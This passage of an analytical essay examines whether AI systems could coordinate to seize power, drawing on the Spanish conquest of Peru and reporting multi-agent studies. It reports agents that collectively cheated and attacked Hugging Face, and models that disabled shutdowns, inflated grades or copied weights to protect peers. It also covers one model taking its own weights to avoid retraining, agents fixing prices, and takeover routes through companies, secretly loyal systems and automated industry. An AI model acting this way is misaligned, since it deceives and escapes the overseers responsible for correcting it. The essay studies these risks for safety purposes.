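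With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. Srinivasan and colleagues mainly blame diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the missed cases or fix the problem. Statistically, those three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap across the models in the study. They explained much less of the gap in a second task, which was to build a news recommender. Mythos Preview's gap on that task was only 3 points.

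Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what a safe system required.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of AI agents in which each agent served a different user. In one of four settings, between 4 and 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they could not.

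Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank each other's jobs without consent about four to seven times a run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A leader helped here too. In groups of four and eight, teams of Claude agents with a leader that ranked the jobs by value beat the single agent.

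These failures would also hinder a group of copies trying to seize power, since each might do its own part and leave the overall plan to another copy. But poor teamwork is weak protection for people if a leader and a written plan can fix much of it, because copies of a capable model would probably think of both.

### Agents that cheated together

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills organised themselves without being told to. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, about 1,200 agents in isolated environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. The cheating led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about 700 of the agents joined in. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that the agents began to call themselves a swarm, and that some gave their peers' participation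 as a reason to carry on. OpenAI cleared the board once without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

Some agents risked their own scores on experiments that would help the others. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, quote METR's finding that agents joined the attack from "a general inclination to help their peers". They doubt that this proves the agents cared about one another, since the agents may have thought of the whole group as themselves. OpenAI instead thinks that training agents to work as subordinates of other agents made them more willing to defer to the group.

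The agents' goals were also unusually compatible. Each wanted a better score, and a way of cheating that worked for one worked for all of them with no extra effort. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, only one programming language could win. This difference probably explains much of why one set of agents helped each other and the other set fought.

This incident is the best evidence that a large group of agents can form and pursue a plan against their developer's wishes. It is weaker evidence that agents would share a lasting cause. The agents were after test scores, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and weakened the models' usual refusals to help with hacking. Anderson expects later groups to have more ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, but concedes that this group's aim stayed modest.

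Anderson's warning about many copies going wrong at once is more convincing. A situation that leads one copy to misbehave will probably lead other copies facing it to misbehave too, even if none has a secret long-term goal. Thousands of copies working inside one company could then turn against it at about the same time. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring them with a model from a different family, which would be less likely to fail in the same way.

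### Models that protect other models

Some models seem to protect other AI systems out of loyalty. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models routine jobs, such as grading another agent's work or clearing files off a server. Doing the job properly would cause the other agent to be shut down or deleted. Nobody told the models to prevent this. They were told only how well they had worked with the other agent in the past.

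All eight models protected the other agent at least some of the time. They inflated its marks, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when another agent was present, but in only 1 per cent when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the job openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

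A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the general pattern in five of the models, although some of its rates were very different. It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected people about as often as AI agents, with no statistically significant difference. The samples were fairly small, but the result counts against a special loyalty among AI systems, and the models may just be lenient towards colleagues.

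Cassel and colleagues found a little more favouritism. They put five models in seven settings, one of which tested whether a model would comfort a subordinate agent that a reviewer had abused. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated agents from their own model family better than other agents, while Grok 4.3 treated other Groks worse. Averaged over the settings, the difference was at most 13 percentage points. Even so, solidarity was inconsistent. In a setting where agents competed for places in a queue, a Gemini agent sent a rival a fake system message telling it to cancel its own jobs.

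Whether AI agents form factions seems to depend more on what they can see about each other than on their weights. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families choose a leader or vote members out. All the agents had the same objective and no reason to favour their own family. When they could see the names of each other's model families, they formed factions along those lines, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the names, the factions followed the false ones. Groups without labels did not split this way.

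*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) suggests that models learned this habit from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders. The models in that study most strongly favoured the consensus of other AIs, though they did not discount human consensus. So AI systems may have learned from people to be ready for group loyalty, without any fixed idea of which group they belong to. A developer could weaken the effect by hiding the labels, and an AI looking for followers could try to exploit it by inventing a label.

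### Passing goals to a successor

An exact copy keeps the original's goals, but better models soon make it obsolete. An AI that trained its own replacement would find it as hard as its developers did to give a model a particular goal. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to it, but a real system might fail to do this.

An AI would have some advantages over its developers in checking whether its successor shared its goals. It could compare the successor's answers with its own on millions of questions, and it might understand both sets of weights better than any person does. But a successor with different goals could give the expected answers until it was in charge. To avoid this risk, an AI might try to delay its replacement, or keep its own weights and look for better tools and more chips. Delay would not help for long if its developer or a competitor would train a better model anyway.

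Models can sometimes pass on traits by accident. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone, and it became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. This worked when both models came from the same base model, so closely related models could pass on a trait through data that looked meaningless to people.

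Subliminal learning is probably too fragile to preserve an AI's goals over several generations. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open-weight models. In one case, a model trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them. The rate before training was 9 per cent. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights.

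A new generation of models often starts from a new base model, which would make accidental inheritance even less likely. An AI in charge of training could influence its successor more directly, for example by choosing the training examples and deciding what to reward. Whoever controlled those choices would have the best chance of winning the successor's loyalty. Mamluk masters also relied on training to make their recruits loyal.

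Competition could also change a lineage's goals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats AI models as lineages that multiply when people deploy them and vary when people retrain them. Versions whose behaviour gets them more chips become more common, whatever the goals of earlier versions.

It is also unclear how much an AI would care about its successors. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus sometimes took its own weights to avoid retraining, which suggests that a model can act to protect its present values. It doesn't show that a model would make sacrifices for a future model with different weights and perhaps slightly different values. The experiments on protecting other models don't show this either, because those models already existed.

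### Rival factions and the civil wars in Peru

If AI systems have different goals, people may face several would-be conquerors. The LessWrong essay that extends the Cortés comparison warns that fear of rivals could make AI factions strike too soon. It suggests that they might race to seize valuable but lightly defended targets such as data centres. A faction with human allies might attack first, and people could try to exploit the divisions between the others.

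The Spaniards in Peru shared a language, religion and king, but they fought each other for most of a decade. Francisco Pizarro's brothers defeated and executed Almagro in 1538. Almagro's followers killed Francisco in 1541 and lost to a royal governor the next year. Gonzalo Pizarro's rebels killed the viceroy in battle in 1546 and were defeated in 1548.

None of this gave the Incas their country back. Manco Inca held out in the mountains and sheltered some of Almagro's defeated followers, who murdered him. His successors kept a small state there until the Spaniards conquered it in 1572. Whichever Spanish faction won still held the cities and most of the native labour, and more Spaniards kept arriving by ship. The Incas could not stop the ships, but people could cut off an AI faction's electricity if they still controlled the power supply.

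Rivals may also collude against everyone else. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers took the channel away, the agents watched a public list of prices and matched each other's prices to the penny. They had no common goal or loyalty to one another, but their customers still lost the benefit of competition.

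## Human allies, human labour and legal authority

Gonzalo Pizarro lost Peru partly because many of his men decided to obey the king's envoy instead of him. A ruler is legitimate when people believe he or she has a right to their obedience. Soldiers who believe this are less likely to desert to a rival who offers them money. A rival may hesitate to attack a captain if it means defying a king. Merchants lend more readily to someone whose government will enforce the loan, and local people have a reason to pay taxes and turn up for work even when no soldiers are watching.

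Conquerors with a weak claim to authority usually relied on someone else's. Cortés used a town council that he had chosen himself, the Mamluks a refugee caliph, the Catalan Company a five-year-old prince, and Walker a Nicaraguan president. Such a claim works only on people who understand it and care about it, so the Requerimiento probably persuaded hardly anyone.

Copies of an AI might stay united without a king if they shared a goal, but they would still need people to run their power stations. Few of those people would accept software as their ruler, so the copies would do better to act in the name of someone the people already obeyed, such as an employer or a government.

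### AI systems in current law

An AI cannot own anything under current law, because it is itself property. As Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the company that created an AI decides whether to retrain it or switch it off, and a court would not enforce a contract the AI made on its own behalf.

To hold property or sign contracts for itself, an AI would have to become a legal person, as people and companies are. Several American states have ruled this out. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a survey of such bills, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced them and four that have passed them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Utah's law forbids government bodies to recognise an AI, land, a body of water or atmospheric gases as a person in either the human or the corporate sense (Utah Legislature, 2024). Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy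 lists as enacted in April 2026, excludes software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person". Its sponsors were worried about companies that had named robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

A bill in Ohio would go further. According to the Ohio Legislature's analysis, it would bar AIs from serving as a company's director or manager, and any property associated with an AI would count as belonging to whoever developed, deployed or operated it.

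These laws deny an AI legal title to property but don't stop it from controlling property in practice. An AI with the password to a bank account could move the money whether or not it was a legal person. But the owner could then call the police, and the bank would side with the owner. Title matters to a would-be conqueror mostly because it affects whom other people will help.

### Acting through users and companies

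OpenAI and other AI companies already sell subscribers personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things in the user's name, through accounts the user connects. The agent needs no legal status for this because the shop is dealing with the user, who owns the money and generally has to honour the purchase.

A misaligned agent could use the same access to rent chips or hire someone to run an errand. But it could spend only a limited amount of money, each payment would leave a record, and the user could disconnect the account in a minute. Access to millions of accounts would be far more useful, though the more accounts an AI used, the sooner some owner would notice.

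A company offers more lasting cover. Its bank account and contracts survive changes of staff, and its suppliers rarely ask who decided to place an order. Normally a person has to register the company and take legal responsibility for it, so an AI would need a human front. A busy owner who approved whatever the software recommended would serve as well as a conspirator, at least until the recommendations became alarming.

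In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations", which would not need a human owner and in which AI agents or robots could sign contracts and hold assets. According to Centuro Global's *Argentina wants AI to run companies* (2026), President Javier Milei defended the idea by citing the Dutch East India Company of 1602, an early company with limited liability, which means that owners do not have to pay a company's debts themselves. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that the bill would still require a human to answer for the new companies' debts.

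According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal status would give AI-run companies an all-purpose key. The Argentine president's office (Presidencia de la Nación) replied that danger makes such status more useful, because legal personality identifies the assets that victims can claim.

That reply is weakened by how easy AI-run companies are to create. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, argues that owners could split one business among a great many companies at almost no cost, each with very little money for claimants to recover (paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). If the companies all ran on the same model, one defect could make them all cause harm at once. An AI trying to hide its property could split it up in the same way.

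State bans would not necessarily keep such companies out of America. American courts enforce foreign companies' contracts, so an AI that could not be a legal person in Utah might still do business there through a company registered in Buenos Aires. A judge might refuse to recognise the arrangement, but by then the AI could have been using the company's money for years.

### An adviser that ends up in charge

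A government would be a more powerful front than a company. In Kokotajlo's version of an AI takeover, AI advisers become the real rulers of the winning side and use the people who obey them to put down rebellions by those who do not. Nobody on the winning side has to intend this. A government at war might keep following an AI's advice simply because the advice had worked so far.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) deals with people who do intend to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could free a leader from this need in three ways:

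- A leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey only him or her.
- Developers could build systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve one person.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use their skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Legitimacy also helps with this, because officers are more likely to stay in barracks if a lawful superior orders them to.

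A short story in the same work shows how the three dangers could combine. In 2030, Nathan Reeves runs an American government project to build superintelligence. He gradually replaces its human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces deploy them without finding the hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

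The systems in the story do what Reeves wants. If they had been misaligned, the same steps could have put them in power instead, since AI systems proposed the secret loyalty, built it and passed it on to their successors. A commenter in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI, and cannot easily use people to control it, because most people oppose the coup. The commenter adds that if the AI then hands over power as promised, it is probably well aligned. Another participant doubts this, since a misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place while the leader was useful, and the leader could still believe that he or she was in charge.

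Reeves gained AI researchers who would not leak and AI soldiers who would not mutiny. He could have withdrawn most easily at the start, when human teams could still do the research and check what the AI systems were building. After he replaced those teams, nobody could tell him whether the systems were loyal. Once the armed forces had deployed the systems, backing out would have meant confessing to a plot. A human ally can therefore leave most easily before the AI has done much for them, which is also when leaving seems least urgent.

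Two earlier cases suggest that a figurehead is better able to break with a conqueror when he can turn to others for support. President Rivas broke with Walker when neighbouring countries were already arming against Walker, and took much of Walker's Nicaraguan support with him. Mir Jafar had no army that could resist the East India Company. The Company made him nawab of Bengal in 1757 and replaced him with his son-in-law in 1760, after he fell behind with the payments he had promised. An AI's human ally who had human soldiers, or advice from a rival company's AI, would be closer to Rivas's position.

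Davidson and colleagues think many precautions would work against both human plotters and misaligned AI. They suggest auditing models for hidden loyalties, watching what AI systems do inside companies, and stopping insiders from tampering with training. These checks don't require knowing in advance whether the plotter will be a person or an AI.

### A thousand people with earpieces

An AI that had won political control would still depend on human labour until machines could do all the work. Cotra and Lee debated how many workers an AI would need if it directed them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested that a thousand might be enough, assuming that millions of robots did most of the physical work, as in a nearly automated factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down.

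Lee accepted the idea in theory, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people and doubted that they would put up with it. He also pointed out that if a thousand people were enough, the AI would hardly need them, since it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Lee later admitted that he did not know whether the true number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

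The number of workers matters because a ruler can imprison a thousand people but not tens of millions who have to travel around doing repairs. Forced labour has worked best where a few overseers could see everybody and count what they produced, as on a plantation. It can also produce skilled work in a guarded building. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed a successful bomber with a team of other imprisoned engineers, who had a strong incentive because good work could win their release.

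Skilled workers who moved around were harder to control. Frederick Douglass, who later became a leading campaigner against slavery, was enslaved in Baltimore in 1838 and sealed the seams of ships in its shipyards. For a few months his master let him find his own jobs and keep whatever he earned above $3 a week. That September he escaped by train.

Dutch railway workers under German occupation are a closer comparison for tens of millions of scattered workers. For four years they ran trains for a government that most of them hated, including trains that took Jews to the camps. In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile called a strike by radio, and about 30,000 railway workers stopped work. They stayed out until the war ended, even though the occupiers retaliated by blocking food shipments to the western cities, which contributed to a famine. Germany sent its own railwaymen to run the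 trains it needed most, but an AI would have no such replacements unless it already had capable robots.

The strike is evidence against Lee's doubt as well as for it. Most people will work under a ruler they dislike, perhaps for years, if the alternative is hunger or prison. They are much more likely to stop work together when someone they regard as the lawful authority tells them to. Such an appeal would be less of a threat to an AI that ruled through a recognised government than to one that ruled openly.

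Cameras and earpieces would let an AI assign a copy of itself to watch each worker all day, removing the old obstacle of too few overseers. If 20 million people worked in three equal shifts, it would need nearly seven million copies at a time. On the assumptions behind Karnofsky's 300 million copies, these would occupy about 270,000 chips. Following live video might take more chips, but probably not so many that a shortage of overseers would stop the AI.

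However, a camera cannot stop a worker from throwing away the earpiece. To make its threats believable, the AI would need police or armed robots wherever it needed electricians. It would also have trouble recognising sabotage, because untrained people make many honest mistakes and a deliberately loose connection looks much like a careless one.

### Legal rights as an alternative to conquest

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems a lawful way to get what they want. Systems that can make and carry out long-term plans could own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. The argument depends on a simple model of conflict, in which people and AI each decide whether to attack the other.

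| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold back** | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| **People attack** | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it.

Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each round of trade earns each side 3 points, and that an attack ends the trade for good. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned more from trade than the 5,000 points it could have gained by a surprise attack. Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too.

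The model leaves out impatience, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is too quick. Suppose each side values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Trading for ever is then worth

3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If a round takes a day, a side that valued next year's gains at less than about 80 per cent of today's would still prefer a surprise attack, however long the trade might last. A chance of more than 0.06 per cent a round that the trade would end for some other reason has the same effect. The particular numbers are invented, but the model needs patient players who expect the trade to continue.

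Trade could continue even after AI became better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that cares only about discovering prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers more efficiently than people can, but any chip it used to control a repair robot would be unavailable for the search. So it might pay people to do the repairs, perhaps with a vaccine formula that it could produce with very little effort.

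This arrangement fails if the people use up a resource the AI is short of. They need energy, though not AI chips. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They also admit that the rights would do little for human safety once AI systems had no use for human labour. They oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, because the copies could soon outnumber people and might coordinate against them.

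Rights could also help an AI prepare a takeover. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* notes the argument that legal personhood would let AI systems accumulate resources lawfully. An AI with its own money and contracts would no longer need a human to hold them on its behalf. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for AI would be disastrous and recommend that natural persons keep control. Salib and Goldstein answer that fines can deter an AI that owns property, whereas one that expects its owner to switch it off has nothing to lose. That seems right for an AI that expects to go on trading, but a fine would not deter one that expected to control the courts.

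People might grant AIs rights and still keep the power to switch them off. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law could allow this even for an AI with a right to continued existence. They think the law would let people suspend a dangerous system in almost every case relevant to safety, if they stored its weights and current state so that they could restart it, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspension would still interrupt trade, and in Salib and Goldstein's model even a small risk of losing future trade can make an attack more attractive. An AI would have more reason to accept the off-switch if it could predict when people would use it and expected to be restarted.

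## Automated industry as a substitute for a home society

An AI that could build its own workers would not have to hire people or guard them. In principle, machines could supply much of what Spain supplied to Cortés. Robots could replace recruits, automated mines and factories could make the goods, and the AI would already have most of the knowledge. Factories in several countries could serve as a reserve if an attempt failed. If those factories could also make more factories, robots and chips without human help, the AI and its machines would be an independent lineage, like Pitcairn's families but with enough industry to fight a war.

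### Von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine might copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, lists some common reasons for thinking self-copying impossible. Some people argued that machines can make only things simpler than themselves, since a factory can make cars but no number of cars can make a factory. Others objected that a machine would need a description of itself to work from, and that this description, as part of the machine, would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever.

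Von Neumann's design avoids this regress by having the machine first follow its description as instructions and then copy it. He imagined a machine with an arm and a tape of instructions, in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape calls for, and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank and switches the duplicate on. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape never has to describe itself. Von Neumann later gave a rigorous proof for a more abstract version, in which the machine is a pattern on a vast checkerboard whose squares can each be in one of 29 states.

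Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine floats in a sea of ready-made, fairly advanced parts. He knew that supplying such parts could make the problem of self-reproduction trivial. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. An AI that copies its weights onto a computer does something similar, because it adds the last piece to a machine that people built.

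### NASA's lunar factory

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the NASA team's design for a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and grow by making machines from lunar soil. Paving robots would melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor, and mining robots would bring in more soil. One section of the factory would extract the useful elements, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would provide the power.

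The seed would take a year to set up and would then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year. If the factory simply doubled every year, it would weigh about 51,000 tonnes ten years after landing. If all the finished machines instead worked together on one new unit at a time, each unit would start work sooner, and the total would grow about 2.7-fold a year. Freitas and Zachary calculate that annual output could reach a million tonnes after ten years and over 4 billion after 18, roughly what all human industry produced at the time.

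Freitas and Zachary call their numbers crude estimates. They chose a 100-tonne seed partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much. They found that some equipment was already close to the smallest size that would work, which for the plant that extracts elements with acid was about a tonne. The lunar factory was supposed to make its own electronics, but modern chipmaking is much harder to shrink. A leading chip had tens of thousands of transistors in 1980 and has over a hundred billion in 2026, and a single extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML weighs more than the whole seed.

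### What 96 per cent closure leaves out

Closure is the share of a self-reproducing industrial system's parts and materials that the system makes itself. Freitas and Zachary apply the idea to energy and information as well as matter. A factory that made all its own parts but needed engineers on Earth to direct it would still lack closure in information. A self-reproducing system also has to make enough of each part, quickly enough.

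*Are self replicating machines feasible*, an engineering paper on lunar factories, adds that the system must also make the tools that make its parts. Filling one gap in what the factory can make therefore tends to reveal others. A factory that cannot make ball bearings needs a bearing machine, which has its own parts, and some of those may need another machine. Freitas and Zachary show that this process ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to produce it. They note that human industry as a whole can make all the machines it uses, but they did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

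Studies of space manufacturing from around 1980 estimated that a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", because a factory would need only small amounts but could not do without them. Typical examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The factories in these studies were not meant to copy themselves, so the estimate may be too high for a self-replicating factory.

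Suppose that a system of 100 tonnes makes 96 per cent of its own mass and doubles once a year. If *c* is its closure and *M* its starting mass, the imports it needs over *n* doublings are

(1 − *c*) × *M* × (2^n − 1)

| Doublings | Mass of the system (tonnes) | Imports for this doubling (tonnes) | Total imports (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 64 | 124 |
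| 10 | 102,400 | 2,048 | 4,092 |

The system imports 4 tonnes in its first year and 2,048 in its tenth. A misaligned AI could try to stockpile vitamin parts before it broke with people, but ten doublings would require a stockpile about 41 times as heavy as the original system. Without imports, the system would stop growing at once and then shrink as its imported parts wore out.

Higher closure reduces imports more than it reduces dependence on them, because the missing parts are usually the hardest to make. With closure of 99.9 per cent, the same system would need only about 102 tonnes of imports over ten doublings. But if those 102 tonnes were all advanced chips, the system would depend on chip factories as completely as before. The Spanish iron in Cortés's brigantines was also a small but indispensable part.

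### What self-sufficient AI requires

Cotra's self-sufficient AI systems would have complete closure, since they and their machines could keep multiplying even if every human died. Cotra says they would need robots to repair, and eventually replace, power stations, cooling systems and buildings just to avoid powering down. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies of themselves on the same chips. Once those improvements ran out, they would need to run the whole supply chain themselves, from quartz mines to power plants.

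Lasting for centuries would be harder. The AI systems would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks all this would take science and technology well beyond what people have.

The definition also requires that the machines already be in place. An AI might be able to run every power plant with robots, but if people were still doing the work when they died, it might not build the robots before the power failed. Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether the AI population is self-sufficient, because a few people still do odd jobs that machines may or may not be able to take over.

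Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and allows that it might exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening, with a median estimate of fifty years. Lee agrees with Cotra that AI may be intelligent enough within ten years, but expects it to lack suitable bodies.

### Hands and repairs

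Humanoid robots were not very useful when Cotra and Lee debated, and Cotra suspects that their brains held them back more than their bodies did. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, the moderator, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that existing sensors cannot record the signals a robot would need to learn this. Others have replied that different sensors could make up for a poor sense of touch, much as radar and laser scanners help self-driving cars whose cameras see less well than people do.

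Machines that people operate at a distance give Cotra's view some support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and later built underwater structures and performed surgery in similar ways. Amputees have farmed and welded with a hook made of two rigid fingers. If a skilled person can do such work with crude hands, a skilled AI presumably could too. Lee partly agrees, as he thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines with, say, bigger knobs.

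Durability is the stronger part of Lee's case. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. The number of robots in service cannot stay above yearly production multiplied by the years each one lasts. A world that made 100 million robots a year could keep 500 million working if each lasted five years. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair it, fewer than 2 million would be working at once. Repairs would raise that number, but robots or people would have to do them.

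Lee's pessimism also comes from reporting on robots that seemed nearly ready. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, which brought students their lunch. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits slowed it down. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 per cent of cases ten years earlier, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

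These are good reasons to doubt a schedule, though neither company had nearly as strong an incentive as Cotra and Binder expect for general-purpose robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation leaves out repairs and assumes that the robot can do everything the worker did. A robot that did a tenth as much useful work would have to last more than a year to pay for itself.

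### Specialised robots and living machines

Lee expects companies to prefer specialised robots because, for most jobs, a robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can carry parts to it. Companies would automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire someone for the rest. Cotra expects AI to learn physical tasks more the way language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing, all at about the same time from very broad training. She thinks the many odd jobs in mining, construction and maintenance would require general-purpose robots.

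Automating the last few per cent of tasks matters much more for self-sufficiency than for economic growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That would make owners very rich. But production would still stop if those people refused to work, so the otherwise automated economy would depend on an input it could not make for itself.

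Cotra can also imagine AI doing without most of this machinery. Superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research, and might design microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, as bacteria do, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Living things show that complete closure is possible on a tiny scale. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, some duckweeds double their mass in less than two days, and one species of bacterium can double in less than ten minutes.

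No living thing makes computer chips, however, and a bacterium cannot run an AI model. Lee compares the problem to building an aeroplane that can land on a branch. Aircraft surpass birds in some ways and are nowhere near matching them in others. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but that a new kind of technology might take decades to develop. Cotra doubts that anyone can show this path to be very unlikely. That doubt is fair, but it means that counting robots may give observers little warning.

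### From ten thousand robots to a hundred million

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to between 100 million and a billion robots. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If factories make 10,000 robots a year and double their output every year, the number of years *n* they need to reach 100 million a year is given by

10,000 × 2^n = 100,000,000

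so *n* is about 13.3. Reaching a billion a year would take about 16.6 years. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree less about the speed of manufacturing than about whether the clock has started. Lee agrees that output and costs become predictable once a product works well enough to sell in quantity, but does not think humanoids have reached that point.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If production doubled every year, they would make about 16 million in 2035, bringing the total ever made to about 33 million. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, which is in the same range. Cotra's ten-year forecast could therefore hold without a billion robots, but on this path most of the 33 million would have to be working and about as useful as people.

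Denain and Rivière estimate that output of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but they warn against relying on this rate because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. They therefore also examined what would limit production if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work.

The tightest limit Denain and Rivière found on humanoid production was the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Existing suppliers could support about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any reducers, and fewer if the robots had very dexterous hands. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production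 of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

Once production reached 10 million a year, doubling it every year would bring it to 100 million a year in just over three years. But Denain and Rivière's estimate assumes that human engineers and workers run the factories, and it mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots. They estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate, not counting suppliers.

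### Models of an automated economy

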